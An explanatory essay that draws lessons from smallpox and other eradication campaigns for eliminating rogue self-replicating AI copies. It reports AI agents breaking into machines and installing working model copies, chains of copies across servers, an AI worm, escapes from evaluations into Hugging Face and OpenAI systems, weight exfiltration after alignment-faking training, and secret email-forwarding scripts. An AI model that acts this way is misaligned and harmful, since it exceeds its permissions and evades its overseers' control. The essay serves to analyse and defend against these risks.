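# Lessons from disease eradication campaigns for eliminating rogue AI copies

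## What eradication means, and what a rogue AI copy is

A rogue AI copy is an AI agent that runs outside anyone's control, on its own copy of a model's weights (the stored numbers that determine how a trained AI model behaves). If such agents spread from one computer to another, could people eliminate every copy, as they eliminated smallpox? Public health workers have more than a century of experience trying to bring diseases down to zero cases and keep them there. Our World in Data's *Eradication of Diseases* (2014) lists two infectious diseases that have been eradicated: smallpox, which the World Health Organization (WHO) declared gone in 1980, and rinderpest, a viral disease of cattle and buffalo, which was declared gone in 2011. Other campaigns failed outright or are decades past their first deadline, for reasons that differ by disease.

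### From control to extinction

"Wiping out" a disease can mean several things. In March 1997, specialists at the Dahlem Workshop on the Eradication of Infectious Diseases set a scale of terms. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* lists them, with an example for nearly every step.

Control is the lowest goal. A campaign reduces a disease to a locally acceptable level and has to keep working to hold it there. Dowdle's example is diarrhoeal disease.

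Elimination means zero cases of a disease or infection in a defined region, again with measures that must continue. The workshop split elimination into two categories, because a region can get rid of a disease without getting rid of its cause. For example, vaccination and clean deliveries protect newborns from tetanus while the bacterium stays in the soil. For measles and polio, elimination means that the infection no longer passes from person to person in the region, and the remaining work is to stop imported cases from starting it again. According to Breman, de Quadros and colleagues (2011), in *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs*, an imported case does not undo elimination unless it sets off extended local spread.

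Eradication is the permanent, worldwide end of natural infection, after which control measures can stop. Dowdle's example is smallpox. Extinction is stricter, because the agent must no longer exist anywhere, even in a laboratory. Dowdle gives no example of it.

Sources differ on where to draw the line between the top two steps. The essay *Challenges to global measles eradication* includes removal of the agent in its definition of eradication, so that new transmission becomes impossible. Read strictly, that definition would exclude smallpox, which the essay lists as eradicated, because laboratories still hold the virus. *Transmission potential of smallpox in contemporary populations* (Gani and Leach, 2001) treats those stocks as a continuing risk to public health. The Dahlem definition avoids the contradiction by requiring only that infection has ended and control measures can stop. Its drawback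 is that a disease can count as eradicated and still, in principle, come back.

### The reproduction number and the immunity threshold

How hard an infection is to eradicate depends first on how easily it spreads. Epidemiologists measure this with the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of new infections one case causes where everyone is susceptible. With an R0 of 2, one case leads to two, then four, then eight.

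Now suppose that a fraction v of the population is immune. Each case still meets as many people as before, but only the fraction 1 − v can catch the infection, so one case causes (1 − v) × R0 new ones on average. The outbreak shrinks from one round of infection to the next when that product is below 1. Rearranging gives the immunity threshold:

v > 1 − 1/R0

Gani and Leach estimated an R0 of 3.5 to 6 for smallpox from isolated populations before the twentieth century, where almost nobody was immune. They found similar values in 30 outbreaks in twentieth-century Europe after accounting for hospitals, which doubled early transmission, and for the roughly half of the population that was already vaccinated. The threshold is therefore between 71 percent (1 − 1/3.5) and 83 percent (1 − 1/6). But R0 depends on the setting as well as the virus. CIDRAP's *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient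 could infect 10 to 12* (2001) reports from the same work that R0 sometimes rose to 10 to 12 in hospitals and in poor, crowded populations, which puts the threshold at 90 percent or more.

Measles is harder because its R0, usually given as 12 to 18, puts the immunity threshold at 92 to 94 percent. An even larger share must be vaccinated, since no vaccine works in everybody. If two doses protect 98 percent of those who receive them, an R0 of 18 requires about 96 percent of people to get both.

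The customary R0 range for measles, 12 to 18, is in some doubt. Fu, Sbarra and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings*, fitted a transmission model to 172 surveys of measles antibodies from 57 countries. Only 22 of the resulting estimates fell within that range, while 129 were lower and 21 higher. For surveys made after 2000 the typical value was around 5, which would put the threshold near 80 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the observation by Breman and colleagues that measles reaches susceptible people even where they are a small part of the population. Some of the low estimates are probably artefacts. Six were below 1, which would mean that measles could not sustain itself even in a population with no immunity, and all six came from places where vaccination had already nearly ended transmission. The spread of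 estimates is still a good reason not to treat any single threshold as a guarantee of success. The formula also assumes that people mix at random, but a country can be above the threshold on average and still contain districts far below it.

Immunity is one way to push the reproduction number below 1. Another is to find and isolate cases early, so that each has less time to infect others. By analogy, a rogue AI copy would have a reproduction number, the average number of further working copies it starts before someone shuts it down. Defenders could lower that number by blocking the copy's access to machines or by finding running copies sooner, and below 1 the population would shrink. The analogy is imperfect in two ways. A virus spreads through its host's contacts, whereas an agent could choose its next machine, so the average from past spread might predict little about future spread. The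 number also excludes stored copies, which could remain after the running population fell to zero.

### The campaigns since 1915

*When is a disease eradicable?* (Aylward, Hennessey and colleagues, 2000) dates the first international attempt to eradicate a human pathogen to 1915, when William Crawford Gorgas, a surgeon and major general in the US Army, set out to rid the jungles of Panama of yellow fever. *The human story* (Aylward and Birmingham, 2005) calls his quest ill-fated. Later campaigns were larger, and most had the backing of the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote. The largest campaign still running is against polio. Wild poliovirus caused 52 registered cases in 2025 and 48 so far in 2026, according to *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (VOA, 2026).

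| Disease | Campaign began | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow fever | 1915 | Failed | Aylward and Birmingham |
| Rinderpest | 1920s | Declared eradicated in 2011 | Our World in Data |
| Yaws (a bacterial skin and bone disease) | Mid-1950s | Failed | Dowdle |
| Malaria | 1955 | Abandoned in 1969 | Our World in Data |
| Smallpox | 1959, intensified from 1966 | Last natural case in 1977; declared eradicated in 1980 | Our World in Data; *Challenges to global measles eradication* |
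| Guinea worm (a parasite that people take in with drinking water) | 1980s | Not yet eradicated; target date moved from 1991 to 2030 in four steps | Our World in Data |
| Polio | 1988 | Wild types 2 and 3 declared eradicated in 2015 and 2019; type 1 persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan | VOA |

Measles and HIV are missing from the table because no one has launched a worldwide eradication campaign against either.

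Eradication campaigns can take a long time to eliminate the last few cases. Guinea worm fell from nearly a million new cases a year in the late 1980s to 15 in 2021, according to Our World in Data, but the campaign still postponed its deadline again. The polio campaign missed its 2000 target. Breman and colleagues found that the last remnants of transmission took a disproportionate amount of work in each of the virus campaigns they compared.

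### What makes a disease eradicable

Aylward and colleagues sort the lessons of the first four campaigns into three kinds of criteria: biological and technical feasibility, costs and benefits, and societal and political considerations.

The Dahlem workshop named three main biological and technical indicators that a disease can be eradicated. There must be an effective way to interrupt transmission, and a practical test that is sensitive enough to find any level of infection that can lead to transmission and simple enough for laboratories everywhere to use. The agent must also depend on humans for its life cycle, with no other vertebrate host and no ability to multiply in the environment. Dowdle adds that an animal host is not an absolute barrier if the campaign can treat the animals too. Rinderpest supports this, since it infected several animal species and was still eradicated. Judgements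 about which diseases can be eradicated also change as tools improve. In 1993 an international task force reviewed more than 80 infectious diseases and judged six of them eradicable. The current list has seven that have not yet been eradicated.

The economic case for eradication is unusual because its special benefit, the end of all spending on control, comes only if the campaign reaches zero cases. With control, spending a little more each year reduces disease a little further. An eradication campaign that stalls at 50 cases a year has saved many lives but still has to pay for vaccinators, laboratories and searches. Dowdle reports that the workshop found standard economic methods poorly suited to eradication, partly because nobody could say how to discount benefits that go on forever. The same money could also pay for other health care, or for eradicating a disease that is easier to eliminate.

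Societal and political conditions determine whether the campaign lasts long enough. Dowdle's list of dangers includes war, countries that do not follow the strategy, and local suspicion that the campaign serves foreign donors. Commitment has to last throughout, even though for most of that time the disease is becoming rarer and so less frightening to the people whose help the campaign needs.

Seven questions put these criteria into a form that fits software as well as microbes:

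1. **Does the agent live where the campaign cannot reach?** Guinea worm spreads among dogs, and that discovery forced the campaign to give up its 2020 target.
2. **Can the campaign recognise carriers?** Practically everyone who caught smallpox showed it. For each person whom polio paralysed, Breman and colleagues report, about 150 others carried the infection without paralysis.
3. **Can it lie dormant?** One malaria parasite, *Plasmodium vivax*, can stay in the liver for years, and the standard treatment for malaria does not touch it there.
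4. **Is there a lasting tool that does no harm of its own?** The malaria campaign relied on an insecticide and a drug, and lost the use of both in many places as mosquitoes and parasites became resistant. The live polio vaccine has itself started outbreaks.
5. **Will every party cooperate to the end?** This covers money as well as politics, since one government or one large donor that leaves early can undo the work of the rest.
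6. **Does anyone keep stocks on purpose?** This is the difference between eradication and extinction.
7. **How would one know it is gone?** A count of zero means something only if the search would have found a case.

### What an AI copy consists of

To put those questions to AI copies, one has to know what there would be to remove. A working copy has five parts.

The weights, which are numbers, make up most of an AI copy's data. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Inference software loads the weights into memory and does the arithmetic that turns an input text into an output, one fragment of a word at a time. Together, these two parts can only produce text. An agent harness turns the text into action. It reads the model's output, carries out the command or web request it contains, feeds the result back to the model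 as new input, and repeats. The fourth part is the instructions, also plain text, which hold the agent's task and its notes from earlier steps. The fifth is the chips, which need enough fast memory to hold the weights. Large models therefore usually run on specialised chips in data centres, though small ones can run on a good laptop.

Some of the parts are scarcer than others. Anyone can download inference software and harnesses, and anyone can write instructions. Capable weights are expensive to train, but once a developer releases them as open weights, anyone can download, run and alter them. Chips are the only part that software cannot copy. Researchers have tested how far AI systems can assemble all five parts unaided. An agent that sends its requests to a model on a company's servers does not count as a rogue copy here, because it has no weights of its own and the company can cut it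 off.

A stored weight file is a table of numbers and does nothing on its own. Something else, such as a person, a timer that someone set earlier, or another copy that is already running, has to start the inference software, point it at the file, and supply the harness and instructions. A virus particle outside a cell is similarly inert, but it decays, whereas a digital file stays exact for as long as its disk works, and anyone can make it last longer by moving it to a new disk.

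Archived weights are stored copies of a published model, on a public hub or a private disk, whether or not that model ever went rogue. Most belong to people with ordinary uses for them. A dormant copy is what remains of a rogue agent that is not running: weights stored with a harness and instructions, ready for a restart. The weight files can be identical in both cases, so their checksums, the short fingerprints that programs compute to compare files, would match. A search for the weight file alone would therefore turn up thousands of innocent owners and could not pick out the dormant copy. The harness and instructions stored with the weights distinguish a dormant copy from archived weights.

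On the Dahlem scale, again by analogy, control would mean keeping the number of running rogue copies tolerably low. Elimination would mean that none are running in a given country or network, with continued measures to prevent re-entry. Eradication would require that none are running anywhere and that no dormant copy can start again, because otherwise those measures could never end. Archived weights could remain after eradication, as smallpox virus does in laboratories, but they are less secure than a laboratory stock because a person could create a new rogue copy by adding a harness and the wrong instructions to an archived model. Preventing that would require deleting the archives too, which is extinction. For a model that its developer never published, the archives might be on a few servers that the developer controls. For a popular open model, nobody has a full list of the archives, since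 a hub can count downloads but not the copies that people made afterwards.

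## How far AI systems can copy themselves so far

To copy itself without help, an AI agent has to gain access to another machine, move weights and a harness there, start the inference software and give the new copy its instructions. By May 2026 open-weight models had done all of this in tests, though only on machines that researchers had made easy to break into.

### Tests before 2026

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test from 2025 in which Pan and colleagues gave an agent direct access to the target machine, so it did not have to break in. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and copied itself in 70 percent of attempts.

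RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published the same year, split replication into tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, copying weights out, deploying them on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested seven leading models on it. The models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to set up copies on it and to keep their access. In 15 of the 20 task families, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

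Scores on separate tasks are a poor guide to whether an agent can complete the whole replication sequence. An agent that completes each of eight steps 80 percent of the time completes all eight only 17 percent of the time. UK AISI cautioned that success on every task would not guarantee replication from start to finish. Its measure of self-replication ability rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, according to Air and colleagues, who add that the institute saw no model attempt self-replication spontaneously.

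While the scores rose, two leading developers gave replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic had treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but downgraded it in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a model's release.

### The Palisade test of May 2026

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, combined the break-in and the copying in one test. In the main experiment, one server hosted two simulated machines on an isolated network. The first held the agent and a set of weights, and the second ran a web application with a single deliberate security flaw. One prompt told the agent to break into the second machine and install a working model and harness there. No human intervened after that.

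The Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models could not, because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so Air and colleagues gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to copy. They included these runs to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up. When Claude succeeded in this test, it installed a working Qwen model on another machine, and Claude's own weights never moved.

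| Model | Weights copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, refusals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
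| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The last column leaves out every run in which the model declined the task, so it measures ability. Counting refusals as failures would lower the success rate of GPT-5.4 from 33 to 15 percent and that of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B from 19 to 7 percent. The higher figure is more relevant for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. The samples are small. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 47 percent.

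To see where runs failed, Air and colleagues tracked eight milestones, four for the break-in and four for the copying. These are the numbers of runs that reached each one, again without refusals:

| Milestone | Opus 4 (36 runs) | Opus 4.5 (37 runs) | Opus 4.6 (36 runs) | Qwen3.6-27B (48 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the web application | 36 | 37 | 35 | 48 |
| Obtained login details | 36 | 37 | 35 | 28 |
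| Logged in to the target | 36 | 37 | 35 | 28 |
| Gained full control of it | 36 | 37 | 35 | 28 |
| Found the model files | 35 | 37 | 35 | 27 |
| Got the weights onto the target | 8 | 32 | 35 | 27 |
| Started the model there | 4 | 26 | 34 | 16 |
| Copy answered a request | 2 | 6 | 29 | 16 |

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, already took full control of the target in every run, so the break-in was too easy to distinguish one Claude model from the next. The rise from 6 to 81 percent over the nine months between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 came entirely from the second half of the task, which consists of moving very large files, installing software and getting a model to run. Developers are training their models to do this kind of ordinary technical work anyway.

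Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. They took machines that an agent had set up and used each as the starting point for an attack on a new target with a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 percent of runs at the second link of the chain and 6 percent at the third.

In a separate demonstration, the researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first. The agent broke into the second machine, copied its weights, harness and prompt there, and launched the copy, which then did the same to the third machine. The chain reached the fourth machine in 2 hours 41 minutes, about 54 minutes per link, and the researchers stopped it there with the last copy still working. At a success rate of 33 percent per link, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 tries, so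 this one completed chain is evidence that such chains are possible but doesn't establish how often they would succeed.

Multiplying these success rates by the number of attempts each copy makes gives the reproduction number. At a 33 percent success rate and one attempt each, copies produce an average of a third of a new copy, and the chain soon dies out. The reproduction number rises above 1 only if each copy makes at least four attempts, or at least 17 at the third link's 6 percent success rate. An agent as capable as Opus 4.6 would need only two attempts per copy.

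### What made the test easy

All of these figures depend on targets that Air and colleagues designed to be weak. Each application had one easily exploited flaw and stored the login details for the whole machine, which real web applications rarely do. The targets had no application firewall, no limit on repeated requests, and no intrusion detection software. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist outside the project quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

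The prompt also named the target. An agent on the open internet would have to find its own, and few machines would be suitable. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two H100s, high-end graphics processors (GPUs) for data centres. The smaller Qwen models ran on one. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory, but they did not test that step.

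Palisade's public simulator uses the measured speeds and success rates but assumes unlimited targets. In it, Opus 4.6 produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling roughly every 53 minutes. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the researchers call this an upper limit. A shortage of suitable machines would slow the growth long before it reached that limit, much as an epidemic slows when it runs out of susceptible people.

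Finally, the models replicated because the researchers told them to. Evidence on whether they would do so unprompted is mixed. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate when they controlled a cluster of machines and came under operational pressure. They also cite a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus took the chance to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials after training on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5 percent. In both studies, researchers designed the situations to provoke the behaviour.

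### Larger networks and cheaper machines

A month after the Palisade test, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a self-spreading program that runs on an open-weight model. The researchers released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws. It installed itself on an average of 20.4 machines (62 percent), and the longest chain of copies reached seven generations. It also read published security warnings and used them to exploit three flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Repairing a fixed list of flaws has been enough to stop earlier worms, but it would not reliably stop this one.

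Most machines in an ordinary office could not hold such a model, so Guan and colleagues' design copies the weights only to machines with a suitable GPU. A weaker device receives only the surrounding software and sends its queries to an infected machine that has a GPU. Someone cleaning the network could therefore leave the weaker devices unable to plan by removing every copy of the weights, but any copy that survived could answer their queries again.

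Anthropic studied much cheaper hardware. In October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) argued that small models may be months away from spreading across poorly secured household devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. Zhou and Freeman found that a model with 9 billion weights could get a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. They also linked 15 television boxes, at about $55 each, and ran a version of Google's Gemma model across them.

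Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a sceptical account of the study, reports that the linked machines produced 0.39 word fragments per second. At that speed, they would need 43 minutes to produce a thousand fragments, or about a page and a half of text. Zhou and Freeman themselves expect such a replicator to be slow, with its population taking days to double.

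Their spreading test used a different model, GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. It reached all eight machines on a test network in four of five trials, and Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that no other open-weight model completed the test. However, the researchers had left the machines' network ports unlocked, and GLM-5.2 is far too large for a television box. Freedom Bunker notes that it ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each target, rather than a copy of itself. The model that ran on the television boxes did not spread, and no test has yet shown a model both running on such a device and spreading copies of itself. Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, assuming that they keep improving at their past rate.

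### Signs of a running copy

A spreading copy leaves traces. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU use, newly started inference software and network scans. O'Reilly thinks the transfers alone would expose most copies, because sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new machine is very noticeable. Household devices would show similar signs on a smaller scale. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* mentions payloads of several gigabytes and unusual traffic between machines. A model split across 15 boxes cannot avoid that traffic, since the boxes have to exchange data for every word they produce.

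But legitimate users of AI do most of these things too. Companies that work with AI move model files and start inference software every day. In some of Palisade's runs, instead of copying the weights from the first machine, the agent downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public hub for AI models, as thousands of developers do. The agent also installed the copies in different ways, so a defender who found one could not simply search for others with the same settings.

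Speed is the other difficulty. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while organisations take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite. In 10 days, one copy could make 240 to 480 others one after another, even if none of those replicated. The comparison is rough because the median covers all kinds of intrusion, most of them harder to notice than a transfer of 119 gigabytes. But detection within a day would still leave time for 24 to 48 copies. Defenders would have to find a copy within about an hour to keep the reproduction number below 1 if every attempt succeeded, though they would have longer if most attempts failed.

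Dormant copies produce none of these signs, so monitoring of this kind would miss them.

### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

During 2026, several AI agents broke out of tests or attacked systems without permission. The most serious case began on 11 July, when agents in an internal security evaluation at OpenAI got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and gained full control of one, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, which summarises OpenAI's investigation. Two AI safety nonprofits, Redwood Research and METR (which had published an analysis of rogue replication in 2024), examined the agents' records. They estimated that about 700 agents took part, according to AND Magazine's *Part 2*.

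The breach exposed some private data and credentials. Press accounts of OpenAI's investigation don't mention any model weights leaving the company or any agents still running after OpenAI stepped in, but that doesn't establish that neither happened. The agents' records show little concern for survival. Some agents recruited others to deliberately end their own runs so the group could learn how the evaluation worked.

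Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the agents also came back and took control of a large part of OpenAI's own computers. If that is accurate, the agents came closer to being rogue copies inside OpenAI than they did at Hugging Face, because their model ran on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began.

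Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had entered the systems of three real organisations. Common Dreams reports that each model was doing an exercise that required it to break into a fictional machine and retrieve hidden text. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Retrieving the text did not require a model to copy itself, and neither account mentions copied weights or a model that kept running after the tests.

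The later cases were smaller:

- **German wiki forum.** In September, Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, reported that an OpenAI agent had taken over a forum. OpenAI called the incident a misalignment. No copying of weights is known, nor any activity after shutdown.
- **Epoch AI.** On 20 October about 40 agents of the research company Trajectory Labs probed the live website of Epoch AI, which runs a mathematics benchmark. Their instructions were to obtain answers that did not exist and never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that some agents found their way back to the real site after the researchers had moved them to a local replica. Trajectory Labs says that they ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI could not confirm. They were after benchmark records, and there is no report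 of copied weights or of agents that outlived the experiment.
- **Government websites.** The nonprofit laboratory Transluce found evidence that agents built by Google and OpenAI had tried to break into US and Canadian government sites, according to Antena 3's *Modelele AI ar putea ajunge să se multiplice singure pe televizoare*. These were attempted intrusions, with no known copying of weights or survival after shutdown.
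- **Email scripts.** On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to forward outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times reports that the agent never ran them, so there was nothing to shut down, and the scripts concerned email rather than weights.

As of late November 2026, nobody has publicly reported a self-sustaining population of rogue AI copies. The incidents show that agents can break into real systems without being told to attack them, and the laboratory tests show that agents can install working copies of themselves on weak machines when told to. No agent is known to have broken into a real system without being told to and then installed a working copy of itself there.

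When computer failures hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase in November, US Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin passed on a technology contact's suggestion that a superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK reports more ordinary explanations: insufficient network capacity at Microsoft, a router installation at the aviation agency, and a software bug at the bank.

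## Smallpox and rinderpest: the two diseases eradicated

When WHO began its intensified smallpox campaign on 1 January 1967, the disease was infecting 10 to 15 million people a year in 31 countries and territories. The last person to catch it naturally fell ill less than eleven years later. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the 1988 WHO history by Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, attributes eradication to both the biology of the virus and cooperation between countries. Donald Henderson had directed the campaign, so the history is a participants' account, though it records many of the campaign's failures in detail.

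### Why smallpox was a good target

Smallpox infected only people, so once transmission between people stopped, no animal could start it again. The campaign had one scare on this point, when a patient in Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo) developed what looked like a smallpox rash after the disease had gone from the country. Breman (2021) recounts in *Smallpox Eradication* that laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta identified the cause as monkeypox, a related virus already known from zoo animals. Research at the time found that it spread poorly between people, so it did not threaten the campaign.

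The rash made smallpox easy to find. People without symptoms did not pass the infection on, so neighbours could recognise anyone who was infectious. Searchers without medical training could show villagers a photograph of the rash and ask whether they had seen one like it. Survivors' faces often stayed pockmarked, which let survey teams discover past outbreaks that nobody had reported. Variola minor, the mild form found in Ethiopia and Somalia, was harder to trace because it rarely left lasting scars and many patients felt well enough to travel.

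The virus also had no long-term carriers. Patients died or cleared it within weeks, so it survived only by infecting new people. In the campaign's later years, staff kept an outbreak on their active list until 42 days after the last patient fell ill. By then the patient's scabs had fallen off and anyone incubating the infection would have become sick, so a village with no new cases was very probably clear.

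Finally, the vaccine was very good. It contained live vaccinia, a relative of the smallpox virus, and field studies found that it protected people for at least ten years, longer than the three to five doctors had assumed. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Permanently End Diseases*, Larry Brilliant, a physician who worked on the campaign, says that it could stop the disease even when given up to six days after infection. The older liquid vaccine spoiled within days in the heat, but Breman and colleagues report that the freeze-dried version lasted at least a month at 37°C, so vaccinators could carry it without refrigeration. With a two-pronged needle that took about 15 minutes to learn to use, one person could vaccinate 500 people a day.

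The nearest equivalent to vaccination for rogue AI copies is patching, which means correcting the software flaws that let a copy into a machine. Patching gives narrower protection. Smallpox vaccine works against variola major, variola minor and even monkeypox, because the immune system learns to recognise many parts of the virus at once, whereas a patch closes one flaw in one program. An agent that can choose among many flaws, like the experimental worm of Guan and colleagues, might use another. Only machines with no flaw that the copy could use would therefore count towards the immunity threshold, and their number would drop whenever someone discovered a new flaw. One advantage of patches is that a software company can send them to millions of machines within days.

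### The Soviet proposal and the American money

Smallpox already had all these biological features in 1958, when a Soviet delegate proposed to the World Health Assembly that all countries join in eradicating it. The Assembly agreed unanimously the next year but set aside no special funds. Until 1966, WHO had at most one medical officer at headquarters and four or five in the field working on smallpox, and progress was slow. Much of the vaccine was also poor. In 1967, according to Breman, only 10 percent of the laboratories that produced it met the standards for potency, stability and purity.

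In 1966 the Assembly approved $2.4 million a year for an intensified campaign. The United States paid for a programme in West and Central Africa. It and the Soviet Union, though Cold War rivals, were now backing the same campaign. Henderson left the US federal public health agency, the Communicable Disease Center (CDC), to lead the work at WHO, where the smallpox staff eventually grew to more than 100.

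The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, estimates that eradicating smallpox cost $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979, or about $300 million in total. International donors paid $98 million of that and the affected countries paid $200 million. Rich countries had a strong reason to contribute because they were already spending far more on protecting themselves against imported cases than WHO's $2.4 million a year.

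### Eastern Nigeria and ring vaccination

The first plan was to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the population in every country. This worked in some places but failed in others, because the people vaccinators missed tended to live near one another. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* gives the example of Central Java, where a 1969 survey found that more than 95 percent of 23 million people had been vaccinated. The province still had over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among the about one million people who had not been vaccinated.

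The alternative was surveillance and containment, often called ring vaccination, in which teams looked for outbreaks, isolated the patients, and vaccinated the people around them. This works when an infection spreads slowly and mostly between people in close contact. Smallpox takes about two weeks to produce symptoms, so a team that arrives soon after the first case can immunise the next people in the chain of transmission before they infect anyone else. The rest of the country can stay unvaccinated, as long as teams find every chain.

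William Foege, a missionary doctor working for the CDC, tried this in eastern Nigeria in December 1966. According to *Western and Central Africa*, another chapter of the WHO history, his team was still waiting for vehicles and supplies when a missionary told them of smallpox in a small village. They borrowed transport and vaccinated people in the village and along nearby roads. The outbreak ended within four weeks, after 19 cases. Missionaries with their own radio network then reported two more outbreaks, of 14 and 5 cases, and the team stopped each within three weeks.

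The team found no other outbreaks in the area, although it had expected many because few people there had been vaccinated since an epidemic in 1950. The disease had arrived from northern Nigeria five months earlier and had spread slowly from village to village, with as many as four rounds of infection in a single family compound.

Foege's team then had clinics across the region report cases by radio each week. Most of the reported cases were near the region's northern border, so the team sent vaccinators there. By May 1967 they had recorded 754 cases and 180 deaths. Transmission appeared to end in June, just before civil war closed the region to the programme. The teams had vaccinated 750,000 of its 12 million people, or about 6 percent.

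Eastern Nigeria was an imperfect test of ring vaccination because teams in the worst-affected areas vaccinated everyone they could reach, including 46,500 people in one week around the town of Abakaliki, and earlier campaigns had left some immunity. Still, the result showed that where doses were given could matter more than how many were given.

In 1968 Foege proposed the same approach for the whole of West and Central Africa. Teams would begin in September and October, the seasonal low, when there were fewest outbreaks to contain. All the countries except Nigeria, which gave priority to finishing its mass vaccination because of the war, adopted the plan in July. These are the cases recorded that year in the nine countries that still had smallpox or had recently had it:

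| Period in 1968 | Cases | Share found by active searching |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | 4,060 | 5% |
| July to September | 828 | 26% |
| October | 265 | 67% |
| November | 215 | 68% |
| December | 140 | 57% |

Cases fell even though teams were looking harder for them, so the fall was real. Some of it was seasonal, but smallpox did not rebound as it had in earlier years. By January 1969 only four countries in the region still had it, and the last known case there was in Nigeria in May 1970. However, mass vaccination continued throughout, reaching 153 million doses by the end of 1972 in a region of about 110 million people. It is therefore unclear how far containment alone would have succeeded.

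Slow spread also hindered the campaign. The epidemiologist Lane notes that groups of as few as 200 people often sustained smallpox for six or more rounds of infection. A small, isolated village could therefore harbor the virus for months after the surrounding district seemed clear.

### House-to-house searches in India

Simple containment did not work in northern India, even though many people there had been vaccinated. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* attributes this to the dense population, health staff who often suppressed reports of cases, and infected people who travelled far. Of the 6,227 Indian outbreaks that investigators traced to a source in 1974 and 1975, 18 percent came from another state. In Ethiopia, only 2 percent of outbreaks came from outside the province.

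In autumn 1973, WHO and the Indian government began sending ordinary health workers to look for smallpox in every village. The first search found more than 10,000 cases, far more than the containment staff could handle. Supervisors reported that the searchers had visited 90 percent of villages, but independent teams found that the true figure was less than half.

The campaign responded by having independent assessors revisit 5 to 20 percent of localities after each later search. Where searchers had missed more than 15 percent of villages, they had to search the whole area again. The campaign later lowered this limit to 10 percent and sent assessors to the places searchers were most likely to skip, such as remote villages and poor neighbourhoods.

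Until the autumn of 1974, smallpox searchers in India questioned village heads, schoolchildren and people at markets, and then they began going door to door. The University of Michigan Library's *India Engages the Pandemic* describes about 133,000 workers visiting 100 million households in 575,721 villages and 2,641 cities within six days each month. Those totals probably describe the plan better than the actual coverage, since the first search had missed many villages.

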